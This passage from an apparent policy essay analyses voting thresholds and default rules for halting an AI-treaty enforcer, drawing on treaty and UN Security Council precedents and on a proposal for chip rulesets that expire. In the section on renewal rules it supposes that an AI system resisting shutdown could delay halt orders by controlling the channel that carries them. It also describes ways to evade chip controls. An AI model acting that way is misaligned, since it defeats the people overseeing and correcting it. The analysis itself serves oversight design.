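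A demanding rule also may not make people talk more. In an interview for Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen said that unanimity did not appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

Laboratory results give the strategic theory mixed support. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, had groups of three and six people vote on a decision like a jury's. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information suggested innocence, as the theory predicts. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, which contradicts the theory. They could account for both findings with a model in which people sometimes choose the wrong action, but do so less often when the mistake would reduce their payoff more.

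When every party must sign, even a small rate of lapses can make a shutdown much less likely. In the 15-party example, suppose that each party that intends to sign fails to do so 5 per cent of the time, and that voting otherwise stays the same. Unanimity would then halt a working enforcer in 2 per cent of votes rather than 4.4, and a faulty one in 13 per cent rather than 28. The experiments therefore weaken the claim that unanimity causes more wrongful halts, but they do not reduce the concern that it leaves faulty enforcers running.

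### When everyone reads the same report

The assumption most likely to fail is that the parties make mistakes independently. If all 15 parties judge the enforcer independently and all vote to halt, the odds of a fault rise by a factor of about 330,000, making a fault nearly certain. But if they all read one technical report, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and vote as it recommends, their 15 votes provide no more evidence than one. A unanimous vote then raises the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to only 4.5 per cent, which is not quite enough to justify a halt even when M is 20F.

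Real parties would fall somewhere between these two cases. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule explicitly for a special class of totally interdependent votes. For anything in between, negotiators would need to know how often each party is wrong and which parties tend to make mistakes together. Allies that share intelligence probably do, and rivals that use the same AI model to analyse the enforcer's records might too.

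The problem is worse if the enforcer supplies the evidence, because a fault may also corrupt that evidence. Suppose that in 30 per cent of faults the enforcer's logs look normal, so each party is as likely to vote to halt it as if it were working. With a threshold of 9, the chance of failing to halt a faulty enforcer rises from 13 to 39 per cent. With a threshold of 6, the parties would still fail to halt a faulty enforcer 22 per cent of the time, and they would halt a working one in more than a quarter of votes.

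More parties would not help. Even with a thousand parties and a majority rule, the parties would still miss almost every fault with normal-looking logs, because they would all be reading the same misleading logs. An intruder could also exploit the same weakness to cause a needless shutdown, by planting signs of a malfunction so that honest parties vote for it.

Giving the parties separate ways of checking would do more good. Each party could submit its own test cases, for which it already knows the right answer, and see whether the enforcer classifies them correctly. Power meters outside the enforcer's control could show whether a disabled data centre had been drawing as much electricity as the alleged training run would have required. However, if the enforcer's chips release only summary claims, all the parties may have to rely on those same claims to judge a disputed computation.

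### What reactor engineers do

Nuclear engineers have long faced a simpler version of this problem. A reactor protection system automatically shuts the reactor down, or trips it, when measurements suggest danger. A false trip wastes money and stresses equipment, while a missed trip can be a disaster. Engineers commonly install three or four channels that measure the same quantity and require two of them to signal danger before the reactor trips.

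Suppose that each channel raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and misses a real danger 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With two-of-three voting, each error occurs about 0.03 per cent of the time. Two-of-four voting doubles the rate of false trips to 0.06 per cent, because there are more pairs of channels that could both raise a false alarm. But it cuts missed trips to about 0.0004 per cent, since at least three of the four channels would have to miss the danger. Operators can also take one of the four channels out of service for testing and still have two-of-three protection.

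Two out of four is less than a majority, which makes sense for the same reason that a high M lowers the halt threshold. Copying that fraction into a treaty would be a mistake, though, because states can form alliances and gain from a false trip, while sensors can't. If any eight of 15 states could halt the enforcer, a violator could try to assemble a coalition of that size.

Redundancy fails when a single cause, such as a calibration mistake, a software bug or a flooded cable room, disables every channel at once. Suppose that one-tenth of the missed signals come from such causes. Two-of-three voting then misses about 0.12 per cent of dangers and two-of-four about 0.10 per cent. The fourth channel therefore makes little difference, although it reduced missed trips by a factor of 75 when there were no common causes.

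Engineers respond by using different kinds of equipment and measuring different signs of the same danger, such as pressure and neutron flux. They also test each channel by feeding it known signals. Treaty parties could similarly hold drills with simulated faults to get a rough estimate of c. However, a state could perform well in a drill and still vote differently when its ally's data centres were at stake.

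### The cost of reaching agreement

The discussion so far has covered only the harm from wrong decisions, but reaching any decision also takes time and bargaining. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a trade-off between the harm people suffer when others make a decision they oppose and the effort of reaching agreement. The harm falls as a rule requires more people to agree, and it disappears under unanimity because anyone can refuse. The effort rises with the number required, steeply near unanimity, when each remaining person can demand large concessions in return for consent. The best rule minimises the sum of the two. Hoffer and Niederjohn observe that research building on the model has concentrated on whether simple majority or unanimity is more efficient, although the lowest total could lie anywhere between or outside them.

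If a halt order needs 11 signatures and has 10, the next state to sign could ask for a trade concession first. A faulty enforcer would continue to do damage while the states bargained.

In Buchanan and Tullock's model, a stricter voting rule protects people from being outvoted on decisions that hurt them. In a halt vote, however, State A can also be hurt when the others decide not to act, because an undeserved sanction then stays in place. A higher threshold therefore protects the parties that depend on the enforcer but leaves those it has wrongly punished more exposed to continued sanctions. Even requiring unanimity does not eliminate the harm of being outvoted.

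For the 15 parties with M at 20F, the expected cost of mistakes per vote is 0.135F at a threshold of 7, 0.069F at 8, 0.067F at 9 and 0.115F at 10. The costs at 8 and 9 are so close that 8 is the better threshold if waiting for a ninth signature lets a faulty enforcer do extra damage worth more than about a tenth of F.

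## Whether inaction keeps the enforcer running or stops it

Under every rule considered so far, the enforcer keeps running until enough parties sign an order to stop it. A treaty could instead use a renewal rule, under which the enforcer stops on a set date unless enough parties agree to keep it running. Negotiators can learn very little from a threshold until they choose between these defaults. Requiring ten of 15 parties to agree makes the enforcer hard to stop if they must agree to a halt, but easy to stop if they must agree to a renewal.

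### Ten signatures under each default

Suppose a treaty has fifteen parties and its enforcer needs ten signatures every year to continue. If six parties withhold theirs, only nine are left and the enforcer stops. If the treaty instead required ten signatures for a halt, the same six parties would have to find four more. In general, when a renewal needs signatures from r of n parties, any n − r + 1 parties can end enforcement by doing nothing.

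This changes the limits on the threshold r. Bad-faith parties now end enforcement by withholding their signatures, so the rest must be able to renew without them, and r can be at most n − a. Holdouts now keep a faulty enforcer running by signing, so r must exceed b. With five bad-faith parties and four holdouts, r can be anything from 5 to 10. A two-thirds requirement is less cautious than it sounds, because it is at the top of this range and a sixth bad-faith party would end enforcement.

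The two defaults give different results only when some parties don't vote. If every party always voted, a renewal threshold of 10 would work exactly like a halt threshold of 6, and a renewal threshold of 5 like a halt threshold of 11.

### Parties that cannot answer

A party might miss a vote because it lost its key, its government collapsed or an attacker cut its communications. The table shows what happens when two of the 15 parties are unreachable.

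| Rule | All 15 parties can vote | Two are unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Ten must sign to halt | Six refusals keep the enforcer running | Four refusals keep it running |
| Ten must sign to renew | Six refusals stop the enforcer | Four refusals stop it |

An absent party counts as a refusal under both rules, which helps whoever prefers the default. The effect on error rates can be large. In the earlier example, where each party is right 70 per cent of the time and a failed halt is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful one, the best rule was nine votes to halt, which is equivalent to seven votes to renew. If all 15 parties vote honestly, both versions halt a working enforcer 1.5 per cent of the time and leave a faulty one running 13 per cent of the time. If two parties are absent, the halt rule leaves a faulty enforcer running 35 per cent of the time and halts a working one 0.4 per cent of the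 time. With the same two absent, each error occurs about 6 per cent of the time under the renewal rule.

A treaty could avoid this by counting only the votes cast, but then a violator would gain by keeping its opponents from voting. If ten of fifteen parties were cut off, four of the remaining five could decide for everyone by a two-thirds majority. The treaty would need a minimum turnout to prevent that, and it would still have to specify whether the enforcer keeps running or stops when too few parties vote.

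Lost and stolen keys also have opposite effects under the two rules. Under a halt rule, a stolen key adds a bad-faith signer and a lost key adds a holdout. Under a renewal rule, a thief can use a stolen key to help keep a faulty enforcer running, while a lost key makes it easier to stop a working one. If two of the four holdouts have lost their keys, they can't sign a renewal either. A treaty that allows for those two lost keys and for five parties refusing in bad faith can require at most eight signatures for a renewal.

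The strongest reason to prefer a renewal rule is that blocking a message is usually easier than forging a signature. Under a halt rule, an attacker who wants a faulty enforcer to continue only has to delay the parties' signatures. An AI system that resisted shutdown could do the same if it controlled the channel that carried the order. Under a renewal rule, either would need valid signatures that the parties had refused to give. But a fixed renewal date helps a violator plan an attack, because it knows months in advance when cutting off six parties would end enforcement.

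Engineers often make the safe state the default. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a power failure drops the rods and shuts the reactor down. A treaty enforcer has no clearly safe state, because halting it wrongly and failing to halt it when necessary both do harm. Existing treaties have had to choose a default under similar conditions.

### Starting and stopping an inspection

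*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the convention's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The OPCW, which administers the convention, says on its *Executive Council* page that the council's ordinary decisions of substance require a two-thirds majority.

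The Council has 41 members, so 31 must object to block an inspection. The state that requested the inspection and the state facing it take no part in the decision, but the threshold is still three-quarters of the full membership. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members have to object, so the inspection goes ahead if nine stay silent. The 12-hour limit makes blocking even harder, because the inspected state has to persuade 31 governments in that time.

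The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default for starting an inspection. At least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve a request within 96 hours, or the preparations would stop. But the default changes as the inspection proceeds. The table lists the rules as they appear in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019).

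| Decision | Votes needed out of 51 | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Begin an inspection | 30 to approve | It does not begin |
| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days | 26 to stop it | It continues |
| Drill at the site | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | It ends |
| End early, on the inspectors' recommendation | 34 to keep it going | It ends |

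If 20 members favour an inspection, 20 oppose it and 11 don't vote, the inspection cannot begin. If the same split arises after an inspection has begun, its opponents can't stop it at the progress report, but its supporters can't get approval to drill or to stay beyond 60 days. The inspectors leave early if they recommend doing so. The same split produces different results because the treaty requires new approval for each more intrusive step and lets approved work continue.

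The rule on the inspectors' own recommendation would adapt well to a treaty enforcer. The engineers who maintain the system could recommend a halt, which would take effect unless ten of 15 parties voted to keep the enforcer running. Parties that lacked the expertise to judge could defer to the engineers by staying silent, rather than guess. The weakness is that a violator would try to bribe or threaten the engineers, who are fewer and easier to reach than governments.

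Neither treaty provides much evidence about how states behave under these rules. The Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Letting inspections proceed by default doesn't help if no state is willing to request one.

### Suspending a prosecution

The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, lets prosecutions continue by default. Under Article 16, the UN Security Council can suspend an investigation or prosecution for 12 months by adopting a resolution, which takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Unless the Council renews the suspension under the same conditions, the case resumes when the 12 months end.

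In November 2013, African members of the Security Council sought to suspend the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven members voted for the suspension and eight abstained, so the cases continued even though no member voted against suspending them. Under a halt rule, a party that does not want to be seen defending a faulty enforcer can likewise keep it running by abstaining.

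Suspensions under Article 16 have also lapsed. In 2002 the Council barred cases against peacekeepers from states outside the court for a year, and it renewed the measure in 2003. In 2004 the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and withdrew its proposal. Because supporters had to win a vote every year, opponents could end the suspension by denying them a majority once.

### How sanctions on Iran came back

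In 2015, Iran agreed with six major powers to limit its nuclear programme, in a deal called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. In return, the Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. The Western negotiators wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could be expected to veto any new ones. The resolution therefore included a "snapback". A state participating in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

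France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent this notification on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, put forward a resolution to preserve the relief. Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the resolution needed nine votes. On 19 September it received four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

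The nine votes against made no legal difference. If those members had not voted, the resolution would still have had only four votes in favour and the sanctions would still have returned. Five more votes in favour would not have been enough on their own either, because Britain, France and the United States, which were trying to restore the sanctions, could each have vetoed the resolution.

Russia and China tried again on 26 September with a draft to extend resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the same result, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September.

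Whether they did is still in dispute. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia said there was no legal, political or procedural basis for the snapback and called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal. Critics also said the three had skipped the deal's 35-day dispute procedure. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participating state. On that reading, a participant that believed Iran had broken the deal could trigger the snapback without proving it.

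Resolution 2231 also contained a second default that worked in the other direction. If nobody triggered the snapback by 18 October 2025, the resolution would expire and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear programme. Each side in the dispute over the sanctions claims that the Council's inaction settled the matter in its favour, and Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains how each relies on a different deadline. Russia, China and Iran regard the snapback as invalid, so they hold that the resolution expired in October and that the sanctions ended permanently. The Europeans and most other Council members hold that the sanctions returned in September and that only the provisions suspending them expired.

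States had already disputed who could use the trigger. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, tried to restore the sanctions by claiming that it was still a participant under resolution 2231. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members opposed the attempt, and it failed. A rule that lets a single state reverse the default depends heavily on which states may use it.

This kind of disagreement would persist if software enforced the treaty. An enforcer could verify State B's signature on a notification, but State B's right to send it might depend on whether State B had itself broken the treaty. The enforcer would act on whatever interpretation its designers had built in. Russia and China can decline to apply sanctions, but parties that rejected the enforcer's interpretation would have to accept the result or attack the enforcer. The treaty should therefore settle who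 may trigger a change of default, and which deadline prevails if two conflict, before any party has a stake in the answer.

### The monitors needed renewal

The snapback had also revived a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to monitor compliance. Inaction had the opposite effect on these bodies. The committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block its work. It had no chair in 2026 because Council members could not agree on how to allocate the posts. In April, the two states also opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report.

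The mandate of the UN's Iran sanctions panel was due to expire on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). On 17 September, 11 members of the Security Council voted for a one-year extension, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The Council had split the same way in March over whether to adopt the agenda for a meeting on Iran, but the 11 votes were enough then because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions.

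After the veto, Britain pointed out that the sanctions remained in force, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. The Council would have to adopt a resolution to lift the sanctions, and it needed one to keep the monitors. Either camp could block a resolution, so the sanctions stayed and the monitors' mandate was left to run out. Russia had ended 14 years of expert monitoring of North Korea the same way in March 2024.

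The practical loss in 2026 was smaller than it may seem, because the Council had never approved any members for the revived Iran panel. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that one possibility was a monitoring team of willing states, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. Such a team could collect evidence, but states that deny the sanctions exist are unlikely to accept its findings.

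A treaty enforcer could have the same split. Suppose its power to disable chips continues indefinitely, but its access to the parties' data centres must be renewed every year. If a party blocks the renewal, the enforcer can still punish but can no longer check whether punishment is deserved. It would be safer to make both powers expire together, or to limit the enforcer to sanctions already in place whenever it loses access to new evidence.

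### A court without judges

The World Trade Organization went further than the snapback in making enforcement the default. Under the trade agreement it replaced, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and the state that won the case is unlikely to agree.

But appointing judges to the Appellate Body still required consensus. The body was meant to have seven judges, with three hearing each appeal. In 2017 the United States began blocking all new appointments, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers. Seats stayed empty as terms ended, and by December 2019 only one judge remained, too few to hear an appeal.

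This let losing states block rulings again by appealing. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. The European Union, China and some other members responded by agreeing to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the arrangement binds only those that join it.

Instead of winning a vote to change the rule on rulings, one member withheld its consent to the appointments the rule depended on. An AI enforcer would also need regular decisions to appoint engineers, replace expired security certificates and approve software repairs. If a halt takes 11 of 15 signatures but the appointment of a chief engineer takes all 15, any one party can eventually leave the enforcer without anyone competent to run it. Keeping the incumbent in office until the parties agree on a successor would remove that danger,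 but it would also let a party that likes the incumbent block every replacement.

### Taking away the need to renew

The European Union's freeze on Russian central bank assets shows how the parties can escape a renewal rule. The Union blocked these assets, now worth about €210 billion, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The sanctions had to be renewed unanimously every six months, so any one of the 27 governments could have released the money by refusing. Hungary had used the threat of refusal to win concessions on other sanctions.

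In December 2025 the other governments moved the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, a weighted vote in which no single state has a veto. They made the change despite objections from Hungary and Slovakia, and the freeze no longer needs a unanimous vote every six months to continue. Hungary's prime minister called the move unlawful.

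This meant that a single government could no longer threaten to block renewal to win concessions from the states that wanted to keep the assets frozen. It also removed a protection Hungary had relied on. Renewal had required the agreement of all 27 governments, but far fewer could replace that rule, just as eight parties could lower a halt threshold of 11 in the earlier example.

A treaty should therefore make its default at least as hard to change as its threshold. Suppose that a halt takes 11 of 15 signatures, but eight parties can replace the halt rule with a renewal rule that needs ten. Eight parties could then end enforcement by making that change and withholding their signatures on the renewal date. Switching to a renewal rule should need at least as many parties as a halt order. Abolishing a renewal rule should need at least as many as a renewal, since otherwise a group too small to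 renew a faulty enforcer could make it permanent.

### Rules that expire on the chip

Aarne and Petrie propose building a default into the hardware. Each ruleset on their AI chips would have a limited lifetime, tracked by a clock on the device, and a chip without an update would lock down when that lifetime ran out. This is meant to stop anyone from avoiding a stricter ruleset by declining to install it. They suggest a lifetime of three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the first versions, so that the parties could fix mistakes quickly.

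Expiry here stops the chips rather than the enforcer. Under an ordinary renewal rule, a lapse frees every party to break the treaty, which helps a violator. When a lapse locks down the chips instead, it hurts everyone with a data centre, including the violator. The exception is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls, which could refuse to sign an update and so shut down its rivals' chips while still using its own.

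In the basic version of the proposal, a new ruleset needs a signature from every approver, a small group of major states or blocs. Any one of them could therefore demand concessions by withholding its signature as the existing ruleset neared expiry. Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing ruleset, so the parties could continue under it while they argued about a new one.

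With few approvers, it is hard to find a good fraction to require for an extension. Suppose there are three blocs. If an extension needs all three, any bloc can threaten a lockdown to extract concessions from the others. If it needs two, a pair of blocs can do the same to the third. If it needs only one, nobody can force a lockdown, but a bloc could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that newer rules existed.

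Technical measures can make secret extensions harder. Chips could report which ruleset they are running, although a state might claim to have lost the ones that do not report. Each approver's signing key could also be kept in a guarded device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting rulesets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to further research. If the device worked, the blocs could safely let one signature extend the rules, because the extension would no longer be secret.

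With 15 approvers, a majority rule for extensions can tolerate more missing signatures. Eight signatures would keep the chips running even if five approvers refused in bad faith and two were unreachable. But a larger group makes it harder to agree on new rules, so repeated extensions could keep a bad ruleset in force for years. Suppose a fault in the rules wrongly restricts State A's chips and one rival refuses to sign the correction. Eight parties would have good reason to extend the faulty rules every three months to keep their own chips from locking down, even if most of them sympathised with State A.

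The treaty could make each extension harder to obtain than the last, for example by requiring eight signatures for the first and ten for the second. This would pressure the parties to agree on a correction, but it would also make it easier for a small group to force a lockdown, which State A's rival might be willing to wait for.

A less damaging fallback would reduce the pressure on everyone. Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline ruleset that chips would revert to on expiry. It would always allow small computations and perhaps most uses other than research and development. Threatening to withhold a signature would then give a party less leverage, because the parties could still run hospitals and businesses on their chips. However, Aarne and Petrie think such a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and they expect that major states would still refuse to be locked out of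 frontier AI research indefinitely.

Aarne and Petrie also mention the opposite view, that a veto over the whole industry could be desirable because AI development might affect everyone's survival. Someone who holds this view would want silence to stop research, and would regard a hostage-taker as a stakeholder withholding consent. The argument is more persuasive for chips used in research than for chips that already run critical services, and Aarne and Petrie suggest applying the veto only to research chips if the hardware can distinguish the two uses.

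Operating licences could have a more forgiving default. A chip might need a signed licence to run, but a licence from any one of several major states would be enough. All those states would then have to agree to disable a chip, which would protect its owner from a hostile government. The same rule would also protect a violator allied with one of those states. If State A exceeded the training cap, its ally could keep issuing licences for the data centre that the other states wanted to disable.

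Whichever default the parties choose, they also have to decide how often it applies. Suppose each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accidental lapse would be about 70 per cent with monthly renewals, 33 per cent with quarterly renewals and 10 per cent with yearly renewals. But less frequent renewals leave mistakes in place for longer. If a fault appears at a random time, the parties wait an average of about two weeks for the next monthly renewal, but six months for a yearly one.

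A treaty could combine yearly renewals with a halt order for emergencies in between, but a group that wants to end enforcement would then choose whichever route is easier. If a halt order needs signatures from nine of the 15 parties and a renewal needs ten, six parties that can't obtain a halt order can still end enforcement by refusing to sign the next renewal. Lowering the renewal requirement to seven would mean that nine parties had to refuse, the same number a halt order needs. If two parties were unreachable, however, seven refusals would be enough.

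## Vetoes, blocking minorities and weighted votes

Every threshold so far has counted each party's signature equally. States of very unequal strength seldom agree to that. Some international bodies give a few members a veto, some give larger members more votes, and some require a majority in each of two groups. Any of these rules would change which states could stop a treaty enforcer and which could keep it running.

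### A veto under each default

The UN Security Council has 15 members, of which China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. Under the Charter article quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, and a permanent member can defeat it by voting against. Any seven members can also defeat a draft by not voting for it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft can abstain and let it pass. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 although four of the five permanent members abstained.

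Suppose the 15 parties to an enforcement treaty copy this rule and require a resolution to halt the enforcer. A violator that wants a wrongful halt must win over all five permanent members and four others, which is very hard. But if the enforcer is faulty and 14 parties want to stop it, one permanent member can keep it running, so the rule works only if none of the five ever blocks a justified halt.

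If the enforcer instead needs a resolution to continue, the same permanent member can use the same vote to end enforcement for everyone. This version works only if none of the five ever acts in bad faith.

Both situations have arisen at the Security Council. In August 1990 it imposed sweeping sanctions on Iraq with no end date, so lifting them required a new resolution. The United States opposed lifting them while Saddam Hussein remained in power. France and Russia pressed for relief in the later 1990s, but the sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an invasion had removed him. Some international lawyers use the term "reverse veto" for this power to keep a measure in force by refusing to end it, and the designers of the Iran snapback used it deliberately.

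The UN mission in Western Sahara had the opposite default, because its mandate would lapse unless it was renewed. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reports that on 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that would have closed the mission the following April and supported Morocco's claim to the territory. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed, with three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. Either draft would have extended the mission by at least six months. Since neither passed, the mission's mandate was to run out the next day, after 35 years.

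A veto over renewals is especially useful to a state that monitoring might embarrass. When Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran sanctions panel in September 2026, the American representative called it part of a wider effort to weaken panels whose reports could implicate Council members or their partners. She cited the panels on Mali and North Korea, which had already ended, as The National reports.

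Permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot veto procedural decisions, so the scope of the veto depends on which decisions count as procedural. In 1945 the governments that sponsored the UN Charter declared that a permanent member could also veto the preliminary decision on whether a question was procedural. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of matters to treat as procedural, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*. A treaty with a similar exemption should list the exempt decisions in advance. Otherwise its parties could disagree about whether switching the enforcer off for repairs is procedural.

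### What the great powers have done with it

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block a decision, which led to gridlock. The UN's founders kept this power only for the strongest states. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes how smaller states objected at the San Francisco conference of 1945 and the major powers made the veto a condition for creating the UN. They argued in a joint statement that the permanent members could not be expected to take on duties as serious as keeping the peace because of a decision they had not agreed to.

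That argument has some force for a treaty enforcer, since disabling a nuclear power's data centres against its will could start a war. It supports a great power's right to block action against itself. Once an enforcer acts automatically, blocking its action means stopping it, so the argument of 1945 would justify letting each great power halt the enforcer alone. A veto over halt orders would instead let one great power keep the enforcer running against the wishes of all the others.

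By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia account for 156, the United States for 94, the United Kingdom for 30, China for 22 and France for 18. Since 7 April, Russia has cast at least two more, over the Iran panel and Western Sahara, and China at least one. The United Kingdom and France have cast none since 1990. These totals understate the veto's effect, because a state may drop a proposal when it expects a veto.

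Permanent members often use the veto to protect their friends. The United States has cast more vetoes than any other member since its first in 1970, most often to block decisions it thought would harm Israel. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list includes one on 18 September 2025, when the United States defeated a draft on the war in Gaza that all 14 other members had supported. Russia has used its veto to protect Syria's former government. If enforcement had to be renewed by a vote subject to veto, a violator with one such friend could end it. If renewal needed nine votes and nobody had a veto, the violator and its friend would need five more members to refuse.

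Requiring two permanent members to object would weaken the veto without abolishing it. Russia vetoed 18 drafts on Syria from 2011 onwards, and China joined it on ten of them, so the other eight would have passed under this rule. The American veto of September 2025 would also have failed. But all 15 vetoes that China cast from 2007 to 2025 were joint vetoes with Russia, so they would still have blocked those drafts. These counts give only a rough idea of the effect, because permanent members would have looked harder for partners if they had needed them.

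The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, can take up a threat to peace when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. Its Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950 allows it to recommend collective measures, including the use of force, but these recommendations are not binding. In February 2022 the Council used this procedure to call an emergency session of the Assembly on Ukraine. Russia voted against the session but could not veto it because the vote was procedural. The Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to five, and Russia ignored the demand.

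Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate after each veto, normally within ten working days. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports on the debate held on 1 October 2026, ten working days after the veto of the Iran panel. The rule does not require any member to change its vote. Security Council Report counts seven vetoed drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, so any deterrent effect has been too weak to offset the growing hostility among the great powers.

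The parties to an enforcement treaty could go further and let a very large majority override a veto. They would have to agree on this at the start, because any party with a veto could block the change later. Amending the UN Charter, for example, takes two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

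### Blocking minorities in the European Union

Large members can also have more influence than small ones without any of them holding a veto. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, most decisions need a qualified majority. This requires votes in favour from at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27), which together must contain at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

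A blocking minority is a group too small to pass a decision but large enough to prevent one. In the European Union, any thirteen states can form one, whatever their population. A smaller group needs at least four states and more than 35 per cent of the population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the Union's people, but they cannot block a decision by themselves.

An enforcement treaty could borrow the idea. Suppose a halt order needs the support of at least ten of 15 parties, which must together own at least 65 per cent of all the parties' AI chips. A party with 40 per cent of the chips could then block every halt on its own. The treaty could prevent this by also requiring at least three parties to object before an order fails for falling short of the chip threshold. The largest owner would then need two other parties to help it block a halt, though it would still have more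 influence than a small state.

Requiring a second majority gives holdouts another way to block a justified halt. It therefore suits parties that worry more about a wrongful halt than about missing a justified one. For example, they may fear a halt arranged by many small states with few chips at stake.

### A veto made of two numbers

A member's votes in the International Monetary Fund depend mainly on its quota, the amount it subscribes to the Fund, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but the most important ones, such as changing the quotas, need 85 per cent of all voting power. The United States, with about 16.5 per cent, is the only country that can block these decisions by itself.

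The United States can veto amendments to the Fund's articles only because amendments need 85 per cent of the votes and it holds more than 15 per cent. The articles do not name it as a veto holder, and it would lose the veto if its share fell to 15 per cent or the required majority fell far enough. Until 1978, an amendment needed 80 per cent of the votes. The members then raised the requirement to 85 per cent, while the American share was shrinking.

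In December 2010 the Fund's governors approved a reform that doubled the quotas and moved votes towards China and other growing economies. The American government supported the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect the next month. Domestic politics in a member with a blocking share can thus delay a reform for five years, even when that member's government supports it.

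Votes weighted by computing power would have the same weakness to a greater degree, because shares of the world's AI chips can change much faster than shares of the world economy. The weights would soon be out of date, and correcting them would need the consent of the parties that stood to lose votes. If one state owned most of the chips at the start, it could meet a majority threshold alone and shut the system down without any other party's agreement.

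### Majorities in two groups

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally gave more weight to the parties that used the most of them. If the parties could not reach consensus on tightening the controls, a two-thirds majority could do so, provided that it accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting must now agree, including a majority of the developing countries that have more time to comply and a majority of the other parties. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it.

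Suppose that a treaty has 15 parties, six of them leading AI states, and that a halt needs ten signatures, including a majority of the leading states (at least four) and a majority of the other nine (at least five). Three leading states or five of the others can then block a halt, but no state can block it alone. If all nine of the other states want a halt, they still need four leading states to sign, although one more signature would bring the total to ten.

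The treaty could define each group by a criterion instead of listing its members by name, since a list would go out of date. The Montreal Protocol's slower timetable, for example, is for developing countries whose yearly consumption of certain chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person. An AI treaty could similarly define a leading state by the number of chips it operates. A state might then hide chips, or buy more, to enter the group where its signature counted for more.

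The parties to the Montreal Protocol have made their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how well the double-majority rule would work in a bitter vote. The rule may still have helped by making it pointless for either group to plan on outvoting the other.

### Measuring what a vote is worth

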